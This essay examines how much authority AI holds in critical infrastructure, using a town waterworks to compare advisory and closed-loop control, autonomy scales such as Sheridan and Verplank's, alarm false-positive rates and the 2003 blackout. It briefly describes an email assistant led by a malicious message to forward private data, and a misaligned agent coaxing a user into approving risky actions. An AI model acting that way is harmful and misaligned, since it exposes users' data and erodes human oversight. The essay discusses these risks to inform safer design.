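# How much authority AI has in critical systems, from advice to closed-loop control

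## Critical systems, control loops and the meaning of authority

Artificial intelligence (AI) can take very different roles in a critical system, meaning one whose failure can kill many people or cut off an essential service. A small waterworks can illustrate these roles. A pump lifts treated water to a tank on a hill, and gravity carries it down to the town. A sensor measures the water level in the tank. An operator in a control room watches that level on a screen and decides how hard the pump should run. If the tank empties, the town loses its water, including the supply to its hospital and fire hydrants.

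Suppose the company that runs the works buys an AI model trained on years of records of the town's hourly water use. The company can install it in three ways. The model can display a forecast of tomorrow's demand, which the operator may use or ignore. It can turn the forecast into a proposed pump setting, which takes effect only when the operator presses "accept". Or it can send the setting straight to the pump, read the tank level a minute later and send another setting. The same model, with the same accuracy and errors, may be used in all three cases. If its forecast is far too low, the operator in the first case sees a wrong number, but in the third case the pump supplies too little water and the tank starts to drain.

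An advisory system makes forecasts or recommendations but cannot act on the process. The version that runs the pump is closed-loop AI, a term from control engineering.

### The control loop

NIST, the US standards agency, describes the parts of a control loop in its 2023 security guide for operational technology (computers that monitor or move physical equipment). A sensor measures some property of the process. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, applies the correction, and the sensor measures again. In a tank that overflows at five metres, for example, the setpoint might be four. When the level falls to 3.8 metres, the controller speeds up the pump, then slows it as the level recovers.

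The simplest rule for the correction is proportional:

pump speed = normal speed + gain × (setpoint − level)

If the gain is small, the level drifts far from its target before the pump responds much. If the gain is very large, delays in the loop can make the pump overshoot and alternate between running too fast and too slow. Many industrial controllers add two more terms, one for the error that has built up over time and one for how quickly the error is changing.

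NIST distinguishes three ways to run such equipment. In an open loop, established settings determine the output. For example, a pump on a timer fills the tank from eleven at night to five in the morning, however much water the tank already holds. In a closed loop, the result feeds back into the next correction. In manual mode, people control everything. NIST also describes monitoring systems with no direct connection from sensor to actuator. The loop then runs through an operator, who has to read the value and act on it, as in the water works with a forecast on the screen.

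Whether an AI acts without approval is a separate question from whether it works in a closed loop. An AI that sets a pump timetable each midnight without approval, and doesn't check the tank again until the next midnight, works in an open loop, so a mistake in the timetable goes uncorrected all day. Engineers rely on feedback because it catches most such mistakes, but a faulty sensor can cause new ones. If the level sensor sticks at three metres, a closed-loop controller will keep pumping into a full tank because every new reading is below the target level.

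Control loops can also be nested. At the water works, one loop may hold the pump's flow at a target, while a slower loop around it sets that target to keep the tank at the right level. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for such arrangements. AI can therefore enter at different depths. It might command the motor directly, or only adjust the level setpoint and leave the rest to conventional controllers. The second arrangement is gentler on the machinery, since the lower controllers can smooth out abrupt changes. It gives less protection to the town, because if the AI moves the setpoint to half a metre, the lower controllers will drain the tank to that level while working correctly.

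### From the pump to the office

Industrial plants arrange their computers in layers, and the Purdue model is a common scheme for describing these layers. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries use this model to list established and potential uses of AI at each layer.

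| Layer | At the water works | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump motor, valves | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | The small industrial computer beside the pump | Lightweight trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | The control-room screen and the software behind it | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
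| 3: site-wide supervision | The archive of past readings, maintenance planning | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers, billing, purchasing | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of plant data |

According to CISA, predictive models typically work in layers 0 to 3 and large language models in the business layers, possibly on data exported from the plant. But the layer is a poor guide to how much the AI can do. A model on the office network whose login can rewrite the level setpoint has more power over the pump than an anomaly detector inside the pump's controller that can only flag problems. CISA prefers designs in which the plant pushes data outward and gives the AI no standing access to the plant's systems. Under such a design, the demand forecaster is advisory, whatever its makers call it, because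 it has no path back to the pump.

### Rules, predictors, controllers and agents

These layers use several kinds of software, and people call many of them AI. Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that an engineer wrote, for instance "if the level falls below 3.5 metres, start the second pump". Anyone who can read the program can work out what it will do. A learned predictor, like the demand forecaster, turns data into an estimate but issues no commands. A learned controller turns sensor readings into commands. Its developers may have trained it by trial and error in a simulated water works, scoring it on steady levels and low electricity bills, so nobody wrote the rule it follows. A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model that can use other software. At the water works, it might read the alarm log, search the pump manual and then change a setpoint through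 the supervisory system. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, as CISA points out, so the same alarm may produce different responses.

A model that only makes predictions can gain control of equipment when the system around it changes. If an engineer adds a fixed rule that starts a second pump whenever forecast demand passes a threshold, the forecast then determines when that pump starts.

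The automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor is at the other extreme. *AI Characteristics for Regulatory Consideration*, a presentation for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Dennis, 2023), illustrates plain automation with reactor protection systems, which follow preset rules and act when process measurements exceed defined limits. The system has full authority over that one action, so nobody has to approve the shutdown, and it contains no AI in the usual sense of something that has learned from data. (CISA's wider definition counts some rule-based safety systems as AI even though they use no machine learning.) Engineers accept this much authority because the action is narrow, they can test the rule, and an unnecessary shutdown ordinarily does far less harm than a missed one.

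### Authority, capability and autonomy

Authority is what a machine is permitted and able to do without a further human decision. Capability is what it could do if allowed. Autonomy is the extent to which it can handle situations nobody programmed it for. The reactor shutdown system has much authority over one action but no autonomy. A language-model agent that can diagnose an unfamiliar pump fault, but only print the diagnosis, is considerably autonomous without having any authority over the pump.

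Writers use these words differently, which causes a lot of confusion. Dennis defines autonomy much as above, as the ability to respond to situations that designers neither programmed nor anticipated. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, which is closer to authority. They use "agency" for the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends partly on the agent's tools. They would say that an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. Authority in a plant requires both, because the machine must be able to act on the equipment with no person standing between its output and the effect.

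Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can be required to consult its user before each action, and a less capable one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. A better model in a critical system therefore does not by itself oblige anyone to give it more control. Several numbered scales rank how much control people hand over, and all of them presuppose that somebody chooses the level.

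Sometimes an AI system has authority that nobody deliberately gave it. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a body that publishes software-security guidance, traces damaging actions by language-model systems to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Its example is an assistant that summarises a person's email. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the plug-in its developer chose can also send them, so a malicious incoming email can make the model forward private information to an attacker. A plug-in that only reads mail, a read-only login, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each prevent this. The water works can make the same mistake if a technician connects the forecaster to the plant archive with an administrator's password that also opens the setpoints. The forecaster could then change the setpoints, even though the manual still describes an advisory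 system.

### Granted and effective authority

Granted authority is what the rules allow a machine to decide, and effective authority is what it decides in practice. The two differ in the version of the water works where the operator must approve each of the AI's proposals. Over a night shift she receives sixty proposals while also handling alarms and telephone calls, and she accepts each one within a second or two. The AI has effectively run the pump all night, even though the rules let it decide nothing.

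Her record of sixty acceptances does not prove this by itself. If she had checked each proposal and all sixty were sound, the log would look the same apart from the timing. Slipping in some bad proposals would show whether she refuses them.

Economists have studied the same gap between people. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model a subordinate proposes projects to a superior who can always overrule him. She finds out for herself which project is best with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises ever more steeply. He finds out with probability e. If she knows, she takes her preferred project, worth B to her. If only he knows, she accepts his proposal, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well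 their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

Differentiating with respect to E shows that the marginal value of checking to her is B(1 − eα), before subtracting the effort it takes. If α is 0.9, that value is 0.55B when the subordinate is informed half the time and about 0.15B when he is informed 95 percent of the time. The better informed he is, the less she gains from checking, and real authority passes to him with no change in the rules. Aghion and Tirole find that real authority also shifts to the subordinate when the superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent.

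Their paper is about human organisations, and it suggests a limit to the claim that authority and capability are independent. Developers and plant owners can fix granted authority however good the AI is. But effective authority tends to rise with capability, because a supervisor who has seen a thousand good proposals has good reason not to examine the next. In the paper's model, an uninformed subordinate prefers to admit ignorance, and an informed one's proposal is at worst mediocre for the superior. This leaves out the case that matters most in a plant, where a learned predictor faces conditions unlike its training data. It will usually still produce a number, and acting on that number may be disastrous.

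Effective authority can move to an AI system without responsibility moving with it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation to AI agents as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as tasks. Under an approval rule, though, the operator keeps the responsibility, and her name is in the log beside all sixty decisions.

### What makes an error catastrophic

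Most errors at a water works cause no harm, because someone notices them or because the tank has water to spare. Catastrophic exposure is the expected frequency of errors that nobody stops in time and that grow into a very large accident. It depends on how often the system errs, which is the factor developers most often try to improve, and also on authority, speed and reversibility.

Authority determines whether a person has a chance to stop an error before it reaches the equipment. Speed compares the time to harm, after which nobody can prevent the damage, with the time to intervene, which a person or safeguard needs to notice, understand, decide and act. If the tank has a floor area of 400 square metres and the pump delivers 100 litres a second more than the town uses, the level rises 90 centimetres an hour. From a level of four metres, the operator has a little over an hour before the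 tank overflows, and a separate float switch near the top would cut the pump's power if she didn't. But a pump that stops abruptly can send a pressure wave down the main that bursts the pipe within seconds. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. Automation can't always be taken out of the loop, however, because some processes have timing requirements that, as NIST notes, people may be unable to meet reliably.

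Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the result. An overflowing tank wastes water, and the operator can fix it by turning the pump down. But if the company also gives the AI control of the pump that adds disinfectant, the AI might add far too much for an hour. The operator can correct the setpoint in a moment but can't take back the water that has already reached people's homes.

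## Scales that rank how much is handed to the machine

The most influential scale of machine authority came from research on undersea vehicles. In the 1970s commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, and engineers hoped to replace some of them with unmanned vehicles that carried cameras and a mechanical arm. An operator on the surface had to steer the vehicle through murky water, often with a signal delay, so it made sense to let a computer do part of the work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) ranked ten ways of dividing the job between the operator and the computer. The table paraphrases the shorter wording that became standard after 2000.

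| Level | What the computer does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Proposes one option | Takes it or ignores it |
| 5 | Carries out its proposal if the person agrees | **Approval** |
| 6 | Carries out its proposal unless the person objects within a limited time | **Veto** |
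| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | **Has to ask** |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | May never hear |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | None |

Two of these steps change the operator's position far more than the rest. From level 5 to level 6, a veto replaces the operator's approval, so the machine now acts if she doesn't respond. If the operator at the water works has gone to answer the door, the pump keeps its old setting at level 5 and takes the new one at level 6. From level 7 to level 8, she loses the guarantee of being told about an action at all. The numbers only rank the levels and don't measure the distance between them. Going from level 3 to level 4, for example, only shortens a list of suggestions, which is a much smaller change than going from 5 to 6.

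A system's rank also depends on which decision is being ranked. The operator of one experimental arm of that period could store a program for taking a nut off a bolt and start it with a button. The arm gave the nut half a turn and pulled. If the resistance passed a preset force, the program treated the nut as still attached and the arm turned it again. The operator decided that the nut should come off, so the arm ranks near the bottom of the scale for that decision. It ranks in the upper half for the decision whether to continue, which the program made after every half-turn.

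### Four stages instead of one rank

Sheridan later helped split the single scale into four. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four kinds of work that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The model was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. They would judge each option first by its effect on the operator's performance, then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

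Suppose two towns, Hilltop and Riverside, both use AI to set the pump that fills their tank. In each town the AI proposes one pump speed, the operator presses "accept", and the computer sends the command. Both systems are at level 5 on the 1978 scale. Their four-stage profiles differ:

| Stage | Hilltop | Riverside |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Low: the operator reads every gauge | High: software reads forty sensors and hides any it rates as faulty |
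| Analysing it | Medium: software forecasts demand, and the operator compares this with the gauges | High: software merges everything into one picture of the tank |
| Choosing an action | Medium: one proposal, which needs approval | Medium: one proposal, which needs approval |
| Carrying it out | High: the computer sets the pump | High: the computer sets the pump |

One night a main bursts in both towns and the tanks start to empty. In each town, the AI treats the sudden drop in the tank reading as a sensor fault, ignores it and proposes slowing the pump, as it does on most nights. The Hilltop operator sees the gauge falling and refuses. At Riverside, the software has hidden the reading and the screen shows a nearly full tank, so the proposal looks sensible and the operator accepts it. She has the same right to refuse as the Hilltop operator, but the software has already selected the information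 she uses to decide.

The older scale understates the role of some systems. Software that sorts alarms and suppresses those it classifies as unimportant would rank at level 1, meaning no assistance, because it does not recommend actions or operate equipment. The same software can rank high on the first two stages of the four-stage model, which is fairer because it determines what the operator looks at during an emergency.

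Unlike levels on a single scale, profiles cannot always be ranked. Riverside is at least as automated as Hilltop at every stage, so it is clearly the more automated of the two. But if a third town fully automates the gathering and analysis and leaves the pump to a person, while a fourth does the reverse, ranking them requires deciding how much each stage counts. Researchers who study how people perform with automation often do this with a combined measure, the degree of automation, which rises with the level at any stage and as automation moves to later stages.

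### Scales written for AI

Regulators and AI researchers have since written shorter scales. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out five levels, which it calls notional, in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027. Level 0 means no AI. At level 1, "insight", AI helps with optimisation, operational guidance or business processes in ways that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control. At level 2, "collaboration", algorithms make recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out. At level 3, "operation", algorithms decide and act under human oversight. At level 4, they run the process without relying on a person. The NRC expects that higher levels may need closer scrutiny.

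EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, ranks AI on four levels, which it describes in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Level 0 AI collects and analyses information, with no direct contact with the end user and no link to a decision. Level 1 AI assists a person who decides. Level 2 AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and level 3 AI may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

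*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal website's guide to EASA's latest proposal, describes two sublevels for each of Levels 1 to 3. At 1A the AI improves the person's perception, and at 1B it helps them choose. At 2A it works towards the person's goal, while at 2B the two share a goal and an understanding of the situation. The person can override the AI at any moment at both 2A and 2B. At 3A a person safeguards the operation remotely and can step in when alerted, and at 3B no person takes part.

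In June 2026 EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, open for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance from levels 1 and 2 to level 3, adding operations in which the end user is remote or absent. The paper has no legal force, but EASA intends it to inform later rules. It proposes two substitutes for constant human monitoring. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" imitates an attentive human.

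Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* describes an earlier version of EASA's level 3, in which a supervising human could override the system at 3A but not at 3B. The proposal's distinction depends more on whether anyone is there to be alerted. An override that waits for an alert is useless when the system fails to detect its own problem. This arrangement comes closest to level 9 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer decides whether to inform the person. Delegated oversight could catch the problems the system misses, provided that the monitor doesn't miss them too.

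Feng and colleagues rank AI agents by the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate all five levels with one assignment, a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At level 1, the user plans the work and the agent helps on request. At level 2, they divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. If the agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides what to do. At level 3, the agent leads and asks for advice. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take control. At level 4, the agent turns to the user only when it can't continue alone, for instance when it needs a password, or when an action is important enough to need a signature. At level 5, the agent works around every obstacle itself, and the user has only a log to read and an emergency off-switch.

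### Where the scales disagree

An AI system "at level 3" has a different role on each of four scales. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer offers a short list of options. On the NRC's, it operates equipment under supervision. On EASA's, it may run with nobody watching. On Feng and colleagues', the agent is in charge but consults its user. The table roughly translates the scales into the terms inform, recommend and act.

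| What the AI does | Sheridan and Verplank | NRC | EASA | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | No level of its own | 1 | 0, 1A | 1 |
| Recommends | 2 to 5 | 2 | 1B | 1 |
| Acts, and a person can still step in | 6 to 9 | 3 | 2A, 2B, 3A | 2 to 4 |
| Acts, and nobody oversees it | 10 | 4 | 3B | 5 (off-switch only) |

The word "approve" causes the most confusion, because a company could truthfully advertise "human approval" whether a person approves every action or only a few. At Sheridan and Verplank's level 5, the person approves every action. Feng and colleagues put an agent that must wait for agreement before each step at level 1, with the user as "operator". Their "approver" is at level 4 and signs off only on the few actions that someone has marked as consequential, while the agent does everything else alone.

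The 1978 scheme and the NRC's scale also rank a reactor's automatic shutdown system differently. The system acts without the operators' approval and they learn of it from an alarm, so it would be at level 7 in the 1978 scheme. The NRC's scale puts it at level 0 because it contains no AI. That scale therefore measures how much a plant relies on learned behaviour, and a plant at level 0 may still contain machines with complete authority over some actions.

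The NRC's scale also has gaps. Level 1 covers only uses that could not affect safety, and level 2 covers recommendations. An AI that estimates the temperature inside a reactor core but recommends nothing fits neither level, because it could affect safety if an operator believed a wrong figure. A system that carries out its own proposal after a person agrees falls between levels 2 and 3, since at level 2 the person carries out the action and at level 3 the algorithm decides. The NRC would no doubt place such systems sensibly, but it would have to use judgement because the definitions mix the human's role with the possible consequences.

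Feng and colleagues argue that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval from its user to earn money poses similar risks to a level 5 agent that can earn it unaided. The level 4 agent would look safer under the 2025 safety frameworks of many AI companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which used an agent's ability to complete certain tasks alone as a risk threshold. Feng and colleagues also ask how an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential, and whether a misaligned agent, one with aims contrary to its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

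In their proposed test for assigning a level, an evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds more and more human involvement until the agent passes a set threshold of success. An agent that passes alone is at level 5. But an unreliable agent with no restrictions would pass only with plenty of help, so it would receive a low level even though nothing stops it from acting. The test doesn't measure how much harm an agent can do without help, which a plant owner also needs to know.

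### Do the levels help anyone?

Sheridan himself wrote in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. By then the scale had spread well beyond robotics, and critics have since objected to it on several grounds.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues think the scale describes the wrong thing. *Coactive Design* (2014) starts with interdependence, the ways in which a person and a machine rely on each other to finish a job. Each has to be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it when necessary. Two pump controllers at level 6 might each give the operator ten minutes to object. One displays the readings it used and the settings it plans for the rest of the night, while the other shows only a countdown and a button. They have the same rank, but only the operator of the first has much chance of spotting a mistake.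 Handing over a task also rarely frees the operator from it, because she now has to follow what the machine is doing as well as the pump.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, puts automation and human control on separate axes, rejecting the assumption that more automation always means less control. He argues that designers should usually aim for high levels of both. His examples include surgical robots, which let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. He accepts that some devices, such as airbags and pacemakers, have to act too fast for any human control, and that these need extremely careful design and testing. He firmly rejects Johnson and colleagues' description of computers as teammates.

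Shneiderman is right about whole systems. For a single decision the trade-off seems harder to escape, since the pump either changes without the operator's agreement or doesn't. The surgical robot avoids it by automating the movement and leaving the choice of cut to the surgeon, which the four-stage model can already express as high automation of the last stage and low automation of the third. Another of his examples doesn't fit any of the ten levels of the 1978 scale. On many jet aircraft, the pilot can engage reverse thrust only after a landing-gear sensor shows that the plane is on the ground, so the human decides and the machine can block the decision.

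Researchers also dispute the evidence behind the scales. David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop such scales, opened a 2018 journal debate by pointing out that experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results and that the models behind them might not describe how operators of complex systems behave. He wanted to repair the levels. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) calls for detailed accounts of how people respond at each level, which engineers could use to build better design frameworks. He cites the scale for self-driving cars as one that needs such detail.

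Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, answer that 65 years was long enough to test the idea. In their studies of operators in realistic nuclear control-room simulators, such models predicted little, and they note that most of the favourable experiments used students on laboratory tasks. They think more detail won't help if the concept is faulty. They say it also distracts designers of highly automated nuclear plants from questions they face, such as whether the crew should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that represents them all, and which crew member should communicate with the automation.

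Jamieson and Skraaning's most damaging examples come from people who tried to use the levels. Several airlines began with a policy that defined levels of cockpit automation as a strict hierarchy. According to a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator, they dropped it after some experience because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions on and off independently, in combinations that don't form a hierarchy. Engineers who automate oil drilling went through two of the best-known scales over five or six meetings. When a speaker asked a workshop in 2014 whether anybody found them useful, nobody said yes. Jamieson and Skraaning add that the self-driving scale leaves out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both can take over part of the driving.

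In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) replies to Kaber and defends the stages and levels he helped devise. He sees a trade-off behind them, in which a higher degree of automation helps people while it works but hurts them more when it fails. He argues that simpler and more elaborate versions of this model can meet some of Kaber's concerns. This is a modest claim. It supports using the levels to form broad expectations, but not to predict how a particular crew will perform.

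Regulators such as the NRC and EASA use levels mostly to decide how closely to examine an application. Two inspectors looking at the same equipment must be able to assign it the same level, but the level doesn't have to predict an operator's reaction time. The airlines' experience should therefore concern regulators more than the weak laboratory results, particularly for a language-model agent that may read a log, draft a message and change a setpoint within the same minute.

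### What a rank omits

Shneiderman deliberately places clocks, mousetraps and land mines in the same corner of his diagram, the one for low automation and low human control, and he calls the mines deadly. Devices in the same corner can differ greatly in how much harm they can do, so the diagram evidently needs more axes before anyone can use it to judge danger.

The scale doesn't capture differences in speed or reversibility. At level 6, the operator has a limited time to object, which could be ten minutes or two seconds. Two seconds is too short to use the veto in practice, so the system is effectively at level 7, where it acts first and reports to her afterward. A controller that sets the pump speed and one that sets the dose of disinfectant may both be at level 7, but the operator can correct only the pump speed after reading the report.

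An agent's risk also depends on what it can physically change. An agent at level 10 that can adjust one pump by two percent may be safer than an agent at level 5 that can open every valve once a tired operator clicks "accept". Feng and colleagues partly account for this with their separate concept of agency, which depends on the agent's tools, and with their proposed autonomy certificate. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may run with a stated model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. Connecting the agent to a second pump would therefore require a new review, even if its level stayed the same.

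None of the scales accounts for how many systems use the same AI model. Suppose 200 towns each run their own pump controller, and each controller has a one in 10,000 chance of failing badly on any night. Some town will have a bad failure about every 50 days, and its neighbours can send water by truck. Now suppose all 200 controllers use the same AI model from the same supplier, and the one in 10,000 is the nightly chance of a faulty update that reaches them all. Each controller has the same rank and the same average failure rate as before, but the failures now hit all 200 towns at once, about every 27 years.

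Regulators consider more than an application's level on a scale. Dennis's 2023 presentation for the NRC lists autonomy as one of eight characteristics to consider, along with others such as safety significance, security, explainability and how often the model changes. The list does not include the number of sites. Dennis also asks how quickly a person would have to act and whether the plant would need to go to a safe, stable state. EASA's 2026 proposal assigns an assurance level separately from the AI level, based on how much damage a failure could cause, so an application with a modest AI level can still face heavy scrutiny.

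Other recent work attaches permission to the task or the action. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the 2026 paper by Tomašev and colleagues, treats reversibility as a property of the task that someone delegates, and argues for tighter limits on authority where nobody can undo the effects. Permission then no longer follows from how capable the agent is. Applied to a language-model agent at the water works, this approach might produce the following rules:

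| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read the alarm log | Nothing to undo | Acts alone |
| Change the pump speed by up to 10 percent | Yes, within minutes | Acts, then reports |
| Move the setpoint for the tank level | Yes, over several hours | The operator has 15 minutes to veto |
| Change the disinfectant dose | Not after the water has left the works | The operator must approve, and a fixed limit caps the dose |

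The company could not give the agent a single level, because the level depends on the action. It could replace the model with a more capable one without changing the table. To let the new model set the dose alone, the company would have to rewrite the last row, and someone would have to sign off on that decision by name.

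## AI that informs operators

An informing system measures, filters, forecasts or raises alarms, but proposes no action. At the water works, it might show that the tank stands at 3.2 metres, predict that the level will fall to two metres by six in the morning, or sound an alarm because the pump is vibrating oddly. If it adds "run the pump faster", it is also recommending. In the four-stage model, an informing system gathers and analyses information, and people decide what to do and do it.

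Diagnosing a fault is close to recommending a response. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes research at Argonne, a US government laboratory, in which generative AI explains the findings of a fault-diagnosis program to nuclear operators. Telling an operator that a valve has jammed is still informing, even when the right response is obvious.

An informing system shapes decisions by selecting what the operator sees. Nobody can watch thousands of readings at once, so control rooms rely on two kinds of alarm. A status alarm reports that a device has changed state, such as a breaker that has opened. A limit alarm reports that a measurement has passed a preset value. Operators attend to what the alarms report and come to assume that nothing is wrong when no alarms appear. But alarms also stop appearing when the alarm software has stopped, and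 an operator who might question a strange reading has no reason to suspect that an alarm is missing.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an AI monitor checks the water works' pump once a minute. It raises an alarm in 99 percent of the checks where the pump has a fault, and in 1 percent of the checks where the pump is fine. A fault is present in one check in 10,000. A million checks then give:

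| | Checks | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Pump normal | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in 100. In general,

share of alarms that are real = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

where p is how often a fault is present, h is the share of faults the monitor catches and f is its false-alarm rate. When faults are rare, (1 − p)·f swamps p·h unless f is about as small as p. The supplier could truthfully advertise a monitor that is 99 percent accurate.

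The operator gets about 14 false alarms a day and one real fault a week. If she spends five minutes on each alarm, she works more than eight hours for every fault she finds. If she ignores them all, she is right 99 times in 100, and each false alarm makes ignoring the next one seem safer. On a busy night she will sensibly deal with something else first. Once she stops checking the alarms, the monitor no longer protects the pump, even though it still detects 99 percent of faults.

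The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold. Suppose the monitor calculates a score at each check and sounds the alarm when the score passes a limit, and that the scores of healthy and faulty pumps form two bell curves of equal width. Raising the limit then has these effects:

| False alarms per normal check | Share of alarms that are real | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 6% |
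| 1 in 10,000 | 45% | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 87% | 35% |

At the strictest setting, the operator has good reason to run to the pump when the alarm sounds, but the monitor misses a third of the faults. A fault that lasts for hours gives the monitor more chances to detect it, but repeated checks help only if the monitor's errors vary from one check to the next. If its training data contained no example of a cracked bearing, it may miss one at every minute's check until the pump seizes.

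Adding a second sensor often works better than setting a stricter alarm limit. If two monitors of the original quality make errors independently, and the alarm sounds only when both detect a fault, they catch 98 percent of faults and produce one false alarm in 10,000 normal checks. About half the alarms are then real, and the monitors miss 2 percent of faults, compared with 18 percent under the stricter limit. Most of this gain disappears if the two monitors share a cable or an AI model.

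### The alarm that stopped in August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to an area with some 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Parts of the United States had no power for four days. The most detailed account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The blackout began at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose control room used conventional alarm software with no AI. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), the fault was in a program of four million lines of code.

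| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages have begun to fall | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software stalls soon afterwards |
| 14:27 | A major line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | No alarm; a neighbouring utility phones about it at 14:32 |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | | The main server fails, then its backup |
| 15:05 | A second line touches a tree and stays off | No alarm |
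| 15:08 | | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | A third line touches a tree and stays off | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The first line disconnects for good | No alarm |
| 15:42 | | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth line disconnects under overload, and the failure spreads across the region | |

The alarm program had stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it until the memory set aside for that data overflowed. When the main server failed, the program moved to the backup server, still stalled, and brought that down too. Both failures automatically paged the computer staff, who did not tell the operators. After the restart, the staff saw every process running and assumed they had solved the problem, without asking the control room whether alarms were arriving.

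Most of the system was still collecting accurate readings. An operator who knew that the alarms had failed could have checked the screens by hand, though at times they took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. The operators also received accurate reports by telephone, but they took the lack of alarms as evidence that the reports were wrong. When the neighbouring utility called again at 15:19 to confirm that the first line had disconnected, a FirstEnergy operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. One employee later told investigators that alarm failures were not unusual.

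The alarm does not deserve sole blame. The Task Force lists four groups of causes:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how vulnerable the Cleveland-Akron area was to falling voltage.
- FirstEnergy's operators did not recognise that their system was deteriorating. The alarm failure belongs here, along with the company's lack of backup monitoring tools and its failure to simulate what would happen if another line went.
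- FirstEnergy let trees grow too tall under its lines. The first three lines to fail were all carrying less than their emergency limits.
- The regional bodies that oversee the grid did not give effective help. MISO, the one responsible for FirstEnergy, had incomplete data in its own monitoring software.

MISO's experience also shows that software can produce too many warnings. Its software listed several hundred rule violations around 15:00. MISO also received alarms about FirstEnergy's breakers, but its operators missed them, partly because they had to look up separately which line each breaker belonged to.

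In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. That is a fair judgment of responsibility, since FirstEnergy could have bought an alarm system that reports its own failure. But designers still need to know how much the alarm system's silent failure contributed to the blackout.

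The alarm failure probably made a large difference. The Task Force calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed would have averted the blackout, which eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts. Before 15:41, disconnecting between 500 and 1,000 megawatts would have been enough to save that line. With working alarms, the operators would have had an hour to act after the first lasting line failure, but they might not have used it. By about 15:45 the shift supervisor was telling his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, yet nobody disconnected any customers in the next 20 minutes. The operators had no simulator training for emergencies, and FirstEnergy had no equipment to disconnect customers automatically.

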